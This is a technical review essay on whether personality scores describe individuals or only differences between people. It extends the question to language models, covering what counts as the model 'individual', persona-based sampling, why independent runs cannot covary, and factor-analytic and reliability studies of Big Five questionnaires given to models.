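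The claim that Ann would have answered differently if she had been less extraverted may only describe how she differs from other people. Borsboom and colleagues discuss a similar claim, "If Einstein had had John's level of intelligence, he would have scored lower." It sounds like a claim about Einstein, but they think it only repeats that Einstein scored higher than John because he is more intelligent. The same claim about height would be about Einstein himself, because a change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that this holds for intelligence or extraversion.

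They also describe Einstein solving a test item, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the two before it and writes 13. Intelligence is not part of this account, because the concept is used to explain why people differ. In personality testing, they add, we usually have no idea what happens between reading an item and answering it.

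The same gap appears in the model's probabilities. Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 probability of answering an item correctly. This might mean each of them, John included, has a 70% chance on any attempt. Or it might mean 70% of them would always get it right and 30% never would, in which case John's answer is not random. If each person answers only once, the data fit both interpretations equally well. To tell them apart, one would have to ask John repeatedly and erase his memory after each attempt.

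A good fit across people also doesn't make it likely that the model holds for most of them. In simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, some individuals followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when most individuals had a different structure.

#### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of construct by what happens inside a person. They do not conclude that latent variables never operate there.

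A construct is locally homogeneous if people differ from one another on the same dimension on which each person varies over time. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that moods, arousal and anxiety may be like this. If they are, a researcher can test ideas about individual processes by comparing people.

A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure across people but different structures within different people. For example, one voter's feelings about a political party might vary along a single line from negative to positive, while another voter's positive and negative feelings change independently. Borsboom and colleagues expect most psychological constructs to be locally heterogeneous. For such constructs, comparing people does not test claims about the processes within any one person.

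A locally irrelevant construct produces differences between people but no variation within a person. A perfectly stable trait is the obvious candidate. If Ann's extraversion never changed, her answers would vary from day to day only through error. Her answers to different items would therefore be almost unrelated over time, and a factor analysis of her daily responses would find no common factor. Borsboom and colleagues regard such a trait as a property of the population, much as income inequality is a property of a country and not of any single household.

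The Big Five are usually described as stable traits, so they should be locally irrelevant, meaning that they don't explain variation within one person over time. But Borsboom and colleagues note that the daily ratings by Borkenau and Ostendorf's students seem to contradict this, because the ratings did show structure over time. Fleeson's results also suggest that variation within a person is not pure error, since reactions to situations account for some of the variation in extraversion. A person could still have a constant trait level underlying the changing states, but it remains open whether the states have the same structure in everyone or different structures in different people.

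### Weinberger and Schimmack

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that no cause can operate only between people. Using Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which represents causes through interventions that set a variable's value, he reasoned that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one part of it, and ultimately for at least one person. On this view, anyone who says that differences in extraversion cause differences in answers must also accept that changing somebody's extraversion would change that person's answers as the model predicts. Of the three kinds of construct, only the locally homogeneous one would allow a causal reading.

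Borsboom replied that there are two ways to carry out the intervention. His example is intelligence, but the same argument applies to extraversion. Suppose Ann's extraversion score is 1 and we want to set it to 0. We could make her less extraverted, or we could leave her alone and replace the population with one whose mean is a standard deviation higher, so that her new score is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. The two are equivalent in the model. Whether Ann smokes, by contrast, doesn't depend on other people, so the only way to change it is to change her. A latent score is like a position in a race. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in 2014 because he finished first, and he would have lost it if somebody else had ridden faster, even if his own ride had been the same.

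This shows that Weinberger's conclusion does not strictly follow, but it gives up a lot. When the population around Ann changes, she still ticks the same boxes, and her answers fall only if we also rescale them relative to the new population. McCrae and Costa hardly mean this when they say that extraversion causes people to go to parties. Borsboom himself finds a purely between-person interpretation neither desirable nor plausible, and he thinks it cannot support searches for "genes for intelligence" or the "neural basis of personality". He argues only that the data don't require the stronger interpretation.

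The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack rejects the premise that a constant cannot be a cause. In *Attack on the Pseudometricians*, a 2024 post on the blog Replication Index, he points out that gravity is constant and still stops him from jumping ten feet into the air. Similarly, the Arctic stays frozen because the temperature stays below zero. A stable cause is real, but it is hard to study because its effects are stable too.

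Schimmack also accuses Borsboom and colleagues of confusing the effect of a thing on its measure with the effect of one thing on another. Suppose a survey asks a man how often he had sex last month. The true number is fixed, but it influences his answer through his memory. When couples are asked separately, their reports correlate at about 0.6, although both partners are reporting the same events. The true frequency is a latent variable that causes both reports but doesn't fully determine them.

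This is right about causation in general, and Borsboom and colleagues overreach if they mean that a stable property can never cause anything. But the examples all involve quantities that we can define without comparing people. The man's number of encounters would be the same if he were the only man alive, and we know what gravity does to a single jumper because our theory covers single jumpers. The dispute is about whether extraversion is such a quantity. Schimmack himself regards the existence of the Big Five as a separate question, which measurement alone can't settle.

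His best example is the study of identical twins who grew up apart without knowing each other. They share their genes but not their surroundings, so if they resemble each other, genes are the likely reason. Here an unobserved, stable cause accounts for a correlation, and genes do act inside individual bodies, but the inference is still about why people differ. As Borsboom and colleagues put it, 90% of the variation in height may be due to genes without anyone's height being 90% genetic. Twin data could therefore show that something stable makes people differ in extraversion without showing whether it works through the same process in Ann as in Ben.

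### One theory for both kinds of data

If researchers can learn so little about individuals from data about differences alone, they can start from a theory of the individual and work out what it implies about both individuals and the differences between them. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) recommend this in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. They want theories written as equations or computer programs, because nobody can reliably work out in their head what a theory with several interacting parts implies. The researcher simulates many people who behave as the theory describes, then looks at how each one changes over time and how they differ from one another. Real data on either change or differences can count against the theory.

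The demonstration uses an existing computational model of panic disorder. In the model, bodily arousal makes a person feel threatened, which raises arousal further. Fleeing reduces the sense of threat. Over days and weeks, the person also learns from panic attacks. Someone who flees concludes that fleeing averted a catastrophe, so they fear arousal more and become more likely to panic again. But someone who sits through an attack learns that it is harmless.

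Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated 500 people for four weeks. All followed the same rules but began with different beliefs about how dangerous arousal is and how well they can cope without fleeing. Borsboom and Haslbeck chose the starting values so that about 20% would develop the disorder. They used one person's records to estimate how arousal and perceived threat predict each other from one minute to the next, and the last week of everyone's records to estimate how five symptoms are related across people. They combined the two approaches and found that people in whom threat more strongly predicts arousal a minute later tend to have more symptoms.

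Data on differences between people can correct a theory of the individual, as happened with an earlier version of the model. In that version, panic attacks always came with persistent worry and avoidance. But a large survey showed that some people have occasional attacks and develop no other symptoms. The researchers then added the beliefs about coping without fleeing, which let the model simulate such people.

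Borsboom and Haslbeck think this works in one direction only. A theory of individuals has consequences for how people differ, but a theory of differences usually doesn't determine the process within each individual. For example, a genetic theory of intelligence is compatible with genes acting through brain volume, through the adaptability of nerve connections, or through many routes at once. They also call the inference from differences to individuals indirect. Data across people rule out some theories of the individual but leave many others possible, as one would expect from Molenaar's simulations.

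For extraversion, this would mean writing down the mechanisms that whole trait theory requires and checking whether they produce both Ann's week and the five factors across people. The panic model shows that this can be done, but it is not evidence that extraversion works that way.

### How much structure people share

In *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people share one personality structure. They asked 93 students to rate their personality up to six times a day for three weeks and collected 8,770 assessments, about 94 per student. Each assessment used 30 of 45 items from a Big Five inventory.

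In their model, the covariance between a student's latent answers to two different items, j and k, at one moment is

λⱼ₁λₖ₁ + λⱼ₂λₖ₂ + … + λⱼ₅λₖ₅ + wᵢⱼwᵢₖ

The λs are loadings on five factors and are the same for everyone. The ws are specific to student i and amount to one extra factor for each person. The model treats each student's latent answers as a Gaussian process in which the similarity between reports fades as the time between them grows, at a rate that differs from student to student. Chen and colleagues compared this model with a version that has only the shared loadings.

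The data favored the model with individual factors by a Bayes factor of exp(10,600), which is the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the data. The ratio is this large because small advantages add up over about 263,000 answers. On average, the model with individual factors gave the observed answer a probability only about 4% higher, and it predicted 41.7% of answers exactly, compared with 40.3% for the other model. It also has 45 extra loadings for every student, more than 4,000 in all, so it would fit these data somewhat better even if everyone were alike.

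Predictions of answers that the model had not seen are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues forecast the final days from the earlier ones, individual factors still helped, but the Bayes factor was much smaller, at exp(43). When they predicted the answers for one trait from the other four, the Bayes factor was exp(716), although the shared model was slightly more accurate for extraversion. So the students differ in structure, and allowing for those differences modestly improves on the predictions of a common structure.

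Dropping the shared part of the model is worse than dropping the individual parts. Chen and colleagues simulated ten people from a model with both parts and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true structure, where 0 is a perfect match. The full model scored 0.13, the shared part alone 0.26 and the individual parts alone 0.53. The test favoured the full model because the simulated people met its assumptions, but the results suggest that it is hard to estimate someone's structure from their own answers alone.

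Chen and colleagues also sorted the students into four groups, putting students with similar structures together. According to slides from their conference talk, in one group the correlation between extraversion and agreeableness is 0.54 higher than in the common structure, and in another it is 0.02 lower. People in the first group may tend to be warm when they are outgoing. The number four deserves little weight, because the analyst chooses how many groups the sorting method returns.

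Chen and colleagues estimated the shared loadings from a separate sample of 5,347 people, who had each answered a 60-item questionnaire once, and then held them fixed when modelling the students' reports. In the separate sample, five factors did better than one to four, but they did not try six. Because the loadings were fixed, the study shows that students depart from the Big Five, but it can't show that the Big Five would emerge from any one student's reports. When Molenaar and Campbell let the number of factors vary, it differed from person to person. Chen and colleagues place personality between a single structure for everyone and a separate one for each person, and the clusters that Golino and colleagues found suggest the same. In the terms of Borsboom and colleagues, the Big Five are then partly homogeneous and partly heterogeneous.

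| What "Ann is high in extraversion" means | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative: she scores higher than most of a population | A definite population in which the items work alike for everyone | One questionnaire from many people, norms, and a test that the items work alike |
| Distributional: her momentary states centre on a high value | Typical moments, accurate reports, and extraversion items that belong together within Ann | Many reports from Ann, and a factor analysis of how her answers vary over time |
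| Causal: a trait inside her produces her behaviour | A process in Ann that links the trait to what she does | Changes in Ann's behaviour when the trait changes, or a theory of the process that predicts both her record and the differences between people |

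## What counts as the individual when the subject is a language model

All three readings of Ann's score depend on Ann being one individual. A researcher who questions her on Monday and again on Friday knows that any difference between her answers is variation within one person. With a language model, the researcher has to decide what counts as the individual. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or whether a prompt defines a population and each answer comes from one member drawn from it. Earlier studies had assumed one or the other without settling the matter, and Sühr and colleagues ran experiments under both assumptions.

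Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, call this the measurement unit problem. A model learns from text by countless people, so it may resemble a population or one average person. They point out that the choice affects any attempt to validate a questionnaire, because nobody can do that with a single individual.

### Five candidates

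Philosophers face the related problem of identifying what would have the mind if a language model had one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the proposals in *Where is the Mind?*, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six, including the weights, a character and a lineage of models. Psychologists can use these proposals without believing that machines have minds. When they score traits, their choice of individual determines which differences between answers count as differences between respondents and which count as variation within one respondent.

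Suppose a model rates "I am talkative" 2 when its prompt describes a shy librarian and 4 when it describes an auctioneer. The difference is variation within one respondent if the individual is the weights (the numbers that training leaves in the model), but variation between two respondents if the individual is the persona.

| The individual is | Between individuals | Within an individual |
|---|---|---|
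| The weights | Different models answering the same questions | One model's answers across runs, prompts, personas and situations |
| The weights with a fixed system prompt | Different models, and one model under different system prompts | Situations, conversations and runs under one system prompt |
| A persona | Different characters, even if one model plays them all | One character's answers across situations and runs |
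| One conversation | Different conversations, even if they open identically | Changes from turn to turn |
| A model family | Families such as GPT and Llama | Versions and sizes of model, and everything each of them does |

Most published profiles treat the weights as the individual. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compares how much scores fluctuate over repeated assessments in models and in people, so each run counts as a retest. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) treats each of its 56 models as one respondent. Beckmann and Butlin report an objection by the philosopher David Chalmers that one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. This variation is less of a problem for attributing traits to a model than it may be for attributing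 a mind to it, since Fleeson's participants also showed nearly every level of every trait, yet their averages were stable. But a person's average reflects the situations they meet in daily life. A model has no comparable set of everyday situations, so its average depends on which prompts the researcher includes.

Defining the individual as a model plus a fixed system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation, narrows the range of behavior. It is also closer to what users encounter, which is usually a model with somebody's instructions. But every edit to the instructions then creates a new individual, unless the researcher can say which edits are too small to count.

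When the persona is the individual, variation comes from three places. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write the variance of behaviour as

total variance = variance between personas + variance within a persona across situations + noise

In data on people the last two terms are hard to separate, but with a model a researcher can repeat one persona in one situation a hundred times, and the spread of the answers is the noise. Beckmann and Butlin complicate this by asking where a persona begins and ends. On one view, a persona is the same individual in every conversation where the same model adopts it, and on another it lasts only for part of a single conversation.

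Beckmann and Butlin also defend treating a single conversation as the individual, because a model carries information forward from earlier parts of a text to later ones in far more detail than the transcript records. In the model Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 such links feeding the prediction that follows the hundredth word or word fragment. None of these links connects one conversation to another. On this view, if a researcher opens a fresh conversation for each item of a 60-item questionnaire, 60 individuals have each answered one item, and none has a profile.

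A model family is the loosest candidate for the individual. Its versions would correspond to measurement occasions in one person's life, but developers retrain and redesign models between versions, so a family is unlikely to be stationary.

Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer to what counts as the individual. In measurement, a study can also account for several levels at once. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) does this when comparing models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. Its statistical model gives each language model, each temperature (the setting that controls how randomly words are chosen) and each prompt its own baseline, so differences at one level are less likely to be mistaken for differences at another.

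### Why separate answers do not covary

The choice has a mathematical consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher asks a model item j in one fresh conversation and item k in another, keeping the weights, the temperature and the rest of the prompt the same, and does this in many runs. Let xⱼ and xₖ be the two answers in a run. The weights and the prompt determine how probable each answer is, the model picks at random according to those probabilities, and nothing passes from one conversation to the other. The probability of any pair of answers is therefore the product of their separate probabilities. It follows that the average of xⱼxₖ over runs is the product of the two averages, and

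Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = E(xⱼxₖ) − E(xⱼ)E(xₖ) = 0

where E stands for the average over infinitely many runs.

The rows of the table are arbitrary. The researcher has put the seventh answer to "I am talkative" next to the seventh answer to "I am sociable", but nothing links the two except the number seven. Shuffling either column would give an equally good table.

The covariance is zero whatever the items are about and whatever the model is like. A model with a strong tendency to describe itself as outgoing would have high averages on both items, but the items still would not covary. A factor analysis of such a table therefore cannot detect the model's dispositions, and failing to find the Big Five this way is no evidence that the model lacks them.

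The correlation between two unrelated items is exactly zero only over infinitely many runs. With 100 runs, it has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A 60-item inventory has 1,770 pairs of items, and about 80 of them will correlate beyond ±0.2 by chance. Software set to extract five components will return five even from these chance correlations.

Covariance appears when something that the answers in a row share differs from row to row. Call the shared thing C. It might be a persona, the answers given earlier in the conversation, or the model itself. If μⱼ(C) is the average answer to item j under a given C, and the answers are independent once C is fixed, then

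Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = Cov(μⱼ(C), μₖ(C))

This is the decomposition used for the typists, with the within part equal to zero.

Suppose again that there are two personas, the librarian and the auctioneer, and that each supplies half the rows. The librarian averages 2 on both "I am talkative" and "I am sociable", and the auctioneer averages 4 on both. Each answer equals the persona's average half the time, is one point above it a quarter of the time and is one point below it a quarter of the time, which gives a variance of 0.5. Within each persona, the answers to the two items are uncorrelated. Across all the rows, the average is 3 and each persona's average is one point away from it, so the covariance between the items is 1. Each item has a total variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the correlation across all the rows is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

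The correlation depends on which personas the researcher chooses. With milder personas, averaging 2.5 and 3.5, it falls to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If the researcher also describes the librarian as anxious and the auctioneer as calm, talkativeness and worry will correlate negatively. These correlations describe the set of personas, as the model interprets them.

A model's earlier answers can also make items correlate, and unlike a persona, no one has to write them. Suppose a model answers two items in one conversation, with the same distribution of answers for each. If it repeats its first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answers independently, the items correlate at 0.4, even if one is about parties and the other about tidiness. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models used in place of survey respondents, describes both effects in its response logs. A model given a detailed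 persona tended to reduce it to one direction, such as "hardworking", and to answer that way on two scales meant to measure different sides of work performance. A model that settled early on one point of the answer scale tended to reuse it for similarly worded items, whichever scale they belonged to.

Peereboom and colleagues' data show how hard such correlations are to interpret. They put two questionnaires in one prompt and ran it 401 times on each of three GPT models. They drew a new temperature for each run, so both the temperature and the earlier answers could differ between runs. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items in every run, so correlations for those items could not be calculated. In GPT-3.5, a scale for honesty and humility correlated at 0.40 or 0.41 with each of four scales for dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. In people, the same four correlations ranged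 from −0.33 to −0.57. The nearly identical values in GPT-3.5 suggest one influence on the whole run more than four relations between traits.

Even if a model is an individual, these correlations need not have the sign found in people, contrary to what Peereboom and colleagues thought. If an individual's traits stay constant, correlations from run to run reflect only what changes between runs. Likewise, if Ann's extraversion were perfectly stable, it would produce no factor in her daily answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They treated each model as an individual, asked every item separately, and left out factor analysis because nobody knows how to draw a proper sample.

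### The case against any human trait score

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that none of these choices yet justifies giving a model a human trait score. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would declare the robot dead if it showed zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know that robot arms have no pulse but don't know that models have no lasting dispositions. Their argument rests on other grounds, however.

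One problem is population mismatch, where factor loadings estimated on people are applied to a language model without checking that they hold for it. A score calculated from those loadings lacks both its usual meaning and the usual grounds for predicting behaviour.

Sühr and colleagues' second reason, construct mismatch, would remain even if the loadings agreed. Psychologists derived the Big Five from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and live among other people, so the useful dimensions for describing models may be different. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust might mean nothing for a model, and that some dimension that is very important for models might have no human counterpart.

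They also appeal to psychologists' definition of personality in terms of differences between individuals in thinking, feeling and behaving. This is the comparative reading again. A single model can be placed among people only if it resembles them in the relevant ways, and its place among models depends on which models one counts.

The position paper illustrates the first ground with an experiment in which Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five inventory 100 times at temperature 1, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. The answers to 18 items never varied, so those items had to be left out. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.25 in GPT-4, compared with a published value of 0.60 in people. The component therefore accounts for about 6% of the item's variance in the model and 36% in people.

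Even the 6% may be an overestimate. Five components computed from 100 rows of 42 unrelated items would typically have loadings a little above 0.2, because components pick up chance correlations. The model's loading on open-mindedness is about that size, and its loading on neuroticism is nearly the same, at 0.24. So for this item the runs contain no clear sign of shared structure.

The experiment refutes treating a model as a population of runs. Sühr and colleagues say this themselves, and explain that testing models as individuals would first require defining a representative sample of language models. Researchers could then test the population argument by estimating loadings across many models and comparing them with human loadings. The argument from constructs is harder to answer, because matching loadings would show that the items group in the same way in models and humans, but not whether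 they do so for the same reason.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests designed for AI systems from the start. Such tests would not borrow factor loadings from human data, but they would still need supporting evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents one such test and reports a gap between how the models describe themselves and how they behave.

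### Using the scores for less

One reply is that many uses of a score do not require it to measure a human trait. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) argues that human questionnaires reveal reproducible differences between model families and between prompt formats, even where the human meaning of the trait does not carry over. It treats the scores as controlled measurements of behaviour. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) claims even less, using "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns in the answers to a standard prompt.

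On this reading, "model A scores higher than model B" compares two sets of answers and requires neither a latent variable nor a human norm group. Sühr and colleagues make a similar concession about benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking hardly did. A ranking can therefore be sound even when the individual scores mean little, although Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are this stable only among models trained on the same data.

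A comparison between models should hold when the wording or layout of the questions changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models and found that answers were acceptably consistent after minor rewording, but much less consistent with the answer options in reverse order. If model A outscores model B only when "strongly agree" comes last, the ranking reflects the layout of the question.

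A score also doesn't have to measure a trait to be useful for prediction. An insurer can use a driver's postcode to predict accidents without believing that postcodes cause them, and a developer could use questionnaire scores the same way if they predicted behaviour. Jung and colleagues tested whether scores for sexism and racism did so. They compared the scores with the language of reference letters that the models wrote for men and women, and with the neighbourhoods that the models recommended to Black and white users. The correlations across models were negative, from weak to strong, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in these tasks.

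With only seventeen models, a correlation must reach about ±0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A dependable negative correlation would still be useful for prediction, since one could reverse the sign. The scale would be misnamed, however, because a sexism score that falls as sexist behaviour rises does not measure sexism. The modest reply therefore works for comparisons under fixed conditions, but each prediction needs its own evidence.

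### Ergodicity remains untested

No published study appears to have tested ergodicity formally for a language model. The closest work, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), concerns people. It uses posts by many users to divide the variance of 26 psychological dimensions into between-user and within-user parts. On average, only 27% of the variance lies between users. The analysis handles each dimension separately and leaves out how they vary together, so it does not test ergodicity. Harry and Feng also note that the within-user share includes measurement noise.

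If 100 copies of the same model get the same prompt and each answers every item 100 times in fresh conversations, all 10,000 answers to an item come from one distribution. The average for any copy therefore equals the average on any occasion, apart from sampling error. This makes the process ergodic in the strict sense, with no need for a test. But the case is of no interest, because the copies have no lasting differences to score and their answers have no covariance to explain.

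An informative test would treat different models as the individuals and different situations as the occasions. Models differ in their average answers, which already rules out strict ergodicity. A weaker form could still hold, in which items that correlate across models also correlate across situations within each model. The index that Golino and colleagues devised for people could be adapted to test this. The data would not be hard to collect. Ten models answering 60 items in 500 situations would give 300,000 answers, slightly more than Chen and colleagues collected from their students.

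## Personas and prompts in place of a sample of people

Separate answers to one fixed prompt cannot covary, so a researcher who wants many rows of data from a single model has to change the prompt from row to row. Researchers usually give the model a different persona for each row and analyse the personas as if they were people in a sample.

### One model, 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for this method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The 2025 version covers 18 models, including versions of Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the others are instruction-tuned.

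Each prompt contained an instruction to respond in a way that matched a short biography, then one item introduced by a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", and finally a rating scale. Combining 50 biographies, five versions of the phrase and five versions of the rating scale gave 1,250 response profiles. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, giving 523,750 answers per model. The items came from a 300-item Big Five inventory, a 44-item one from a different research tradition, and tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

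Serapio-García and colleagues gave the model each item in a separate prompt and recorded the option to which it assigned the highest probability. The answers therefore did not depend on chance, and two items could correlate only because the biography or the wording affected both answers.

Most of the biographies contain little about personality. One person blogs about saltwater aquariums, is allergic to peanuts and hopes to own a ferret. A few biographies are more direct, such as one that describes a person as "usually very shy". The model has to use material like this to rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition".

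The first test was reliability, meaning whether the items of one scale give consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's α. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Serapio-García and colleagues count an α of 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent. Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest instruction-tuned version of PaLM, reached 0.95 to 0.98 on the five scales of the long inventory, and GPT-4o reached 0.95 to 0.97. The base versions of Llama 2 mostly scored close to zero. High α values are easier to reach on the long inventory because it has 60 items per trait and α rises with the number of items. A value of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.35, and an average correlation of 0.1 would give 0.87.

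The validity tests were harder to pass. If both inventories measure extraversion, profiles that score high on one should score high on the other. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was 0.90 in Flan-PaLM 540B and in GPT-4o, and about zero in the Llama 2 base models. Scores for different traits should correlate much less. Serapio-García and colleagues required an average gap of at least 0.40, and it was 0.51 in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 in GPT-4o. Scores also had to correlate with other tests as they do in people. For example, conscientiousness in Flan-PaLM 540B correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. Base models failed, and among instruction-tuned models the larger ones generally did better.

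In a last test, Serapio-García and colleagues added adjectives to the biographies to set one trait at one of nine levels. For extraversion, these ran from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". Four models then wrote social media posts as the resulting 2,250 characters, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The estimates correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

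*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, accepts the finding and calls the result a "psychometrically valid synthetic personality". It adds that, unlike a stable human disposition, this personality is easy to steer with prompts.

The 1,250 rows contain at most 50 independent characters, because each biography appears 25 times with slightly different wording around it. Two of the 50 are the same widowed photographer with the sentences reordered. A correlation of about 0.1 would be highly significant with 1,250 independent rows, but with 50 it must be about 0.28 to reach the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.90 is well above that threshold, but smaller ones might not reach it.

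Serapio-García and colleagues partly concede the point. They give the repeated biographies as one reason for not relying on factor analysis, and add that they were not designing a new test. Their main reason is that they score each trait as a plain average of its items, so they think it is enough for these averages to behave as expected. That is fair if the aim is to rank characters, but it leaves open whether the items group into five traits.

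They did run a factor analysis as an exploration, extracting five factors. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, a little over 72% of the items loaded at 0.30 or more on the factor they belong to in people, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even in the better models, some factors fit their labels poorly. GPT-4o's openness factor correlated at 0.90 with the ordinary openness score, but its extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with the extraversion score.

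### High reliability without five factors

Sühr and colleagues had objected to an early version of this work in 2023. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, and collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each setting. In two settings the model answered as 100 different characters, either with a fresh conversation for every item or with all items in one conversation. In a third, without characters, they fixed the first answer at one of the five options and let the model complete the other 59 items. They also tried using neither characters nor a fixed first answer, but most items then got the same answer every time, even at higher temperatures, so factor analysis was impossible.

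In people, a principal components analysis of BFI-2 responses gives five clearly separated components, one for each trait. The 12 items for a trait load on the same component, with reverse-keyed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the three models showed this pattern in any setting. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

Confirmatory factor analysis puts numbers on this. The comparative fit index runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.95. The table shows it for GPT-4 with personas, next to values for people. (The human value in the last row comes from a different inventory.)

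| Model tested | GPT-4, one conversation | GPT-4, fresh conversations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per trait, each trait alone | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Three narrower factors per trait | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All five traits together | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The fit for people is also below 0.95, a result similar to the failed test by McCrae and colleagues that Borsboom discussed. A single factor fits each trait about equally badly for people and GPT-4. Splitting each trait into the three narrower scales that the BFI-2 was built around (sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion) improves the fit a lot for people but worsens it for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 when all five traits were tested together.

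Despite this, the reliability figures looked good. With fresh conversations, α averaged 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Llama 2, against 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues conclude that such values mean nothing unless the underlying factor model fits. They suggested that PaLM's α was higher either because its questionnaire was longer or because it was a better model. The length is enough to explain the difference. An α of 0.90 on 12 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of 0.43, and 60 items that correlated this strongly would have an α of 0.98. By this measure, GPT-4 in 2023 was as consistent as Flan-PaLM 540B. The two studies therefore differ less in their data than in their standard of proof. Both found internally consistent scales whose items do not group quite as they do in people.

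In a second experiment, without personas, Sühr and colleagues compared the three models with just over a million people who had taken a 50-item inventory online, to test for a response bias toward agreement. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they subtracted each respondent's average on reverse-keyed items from the average on ordinary ones. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with every item scores 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. A model with this bias gets a higher extraversion score when most of the items describe being outgoing than when most describe being quiet.

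Peereboom and colleagues, who varied the temperature and not the persona, have a practical reason for studying factors. If a latent variable, such as a dark personality pattern, caused a model's undesired answers, developers would know where to look for harmful output. If the model has no such variable, they would be looking for something that doesn't exist, hence the "cognitive phantoms" in the paper's title.

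### Tucker's coefficient and the shuffled items

All of these models are now old. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with 263 employees in Lithuania who had answered 68 items about organisational change, work engagement and their own performance. The method is similar, although the items are not about the Big Five. The models received profile cards describing real respondents and filled in the questionnaires as those people.

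One of the measures was Tucker's congruence coefficient, which psychologists use to judge whether a factor found in one group matches a factor found in another. If item i loads aᵢ on the factor in people and bᵢ in the model, the coefficient is

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 when two factors' loadings are proportional. By a common rule of thumb, the factors count as the same if the coefficient is above 0.95 and as fairly similar if it is from 0.85 to 0.94.

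Unlike a correlation, φ does not subtract the averages first, so it can be high when all the loadings are positive, whatever their order. If six items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in people, and a model has the same loadings in reverse order, φ is 2.36/2.71, or 0.87. By the rule of thumb the factors are fairly similar, even though the item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in the model.

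An item permutation test addresses this problem. The researcher shuffles the items many times, so that each loading is paired with a random item, and calculates φ for each shuffle. In the example, the shuffled values average 0.94, so a φ of about that size is expected even when a model's loadings don't reflect which items matter most. In the audit, φ for work engagement fell within the range of the shuffled values for 10 of the 37 models.

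For those ten models, a high φ is not evidence that the factor is the same as in people, but their results are not good evidence of a difference either. If all the items load about equally in people, shuffling them barely changes φ, so even a perfect copy of the human factor would not do clearly better than chance. The other 27 models did better than chance.

The audit also combined six kinds of similarity to the human data, from item distributions to group differences, into a single score. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents from the distributions and correlations in other people's answers, scored 0.82 without a language model. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

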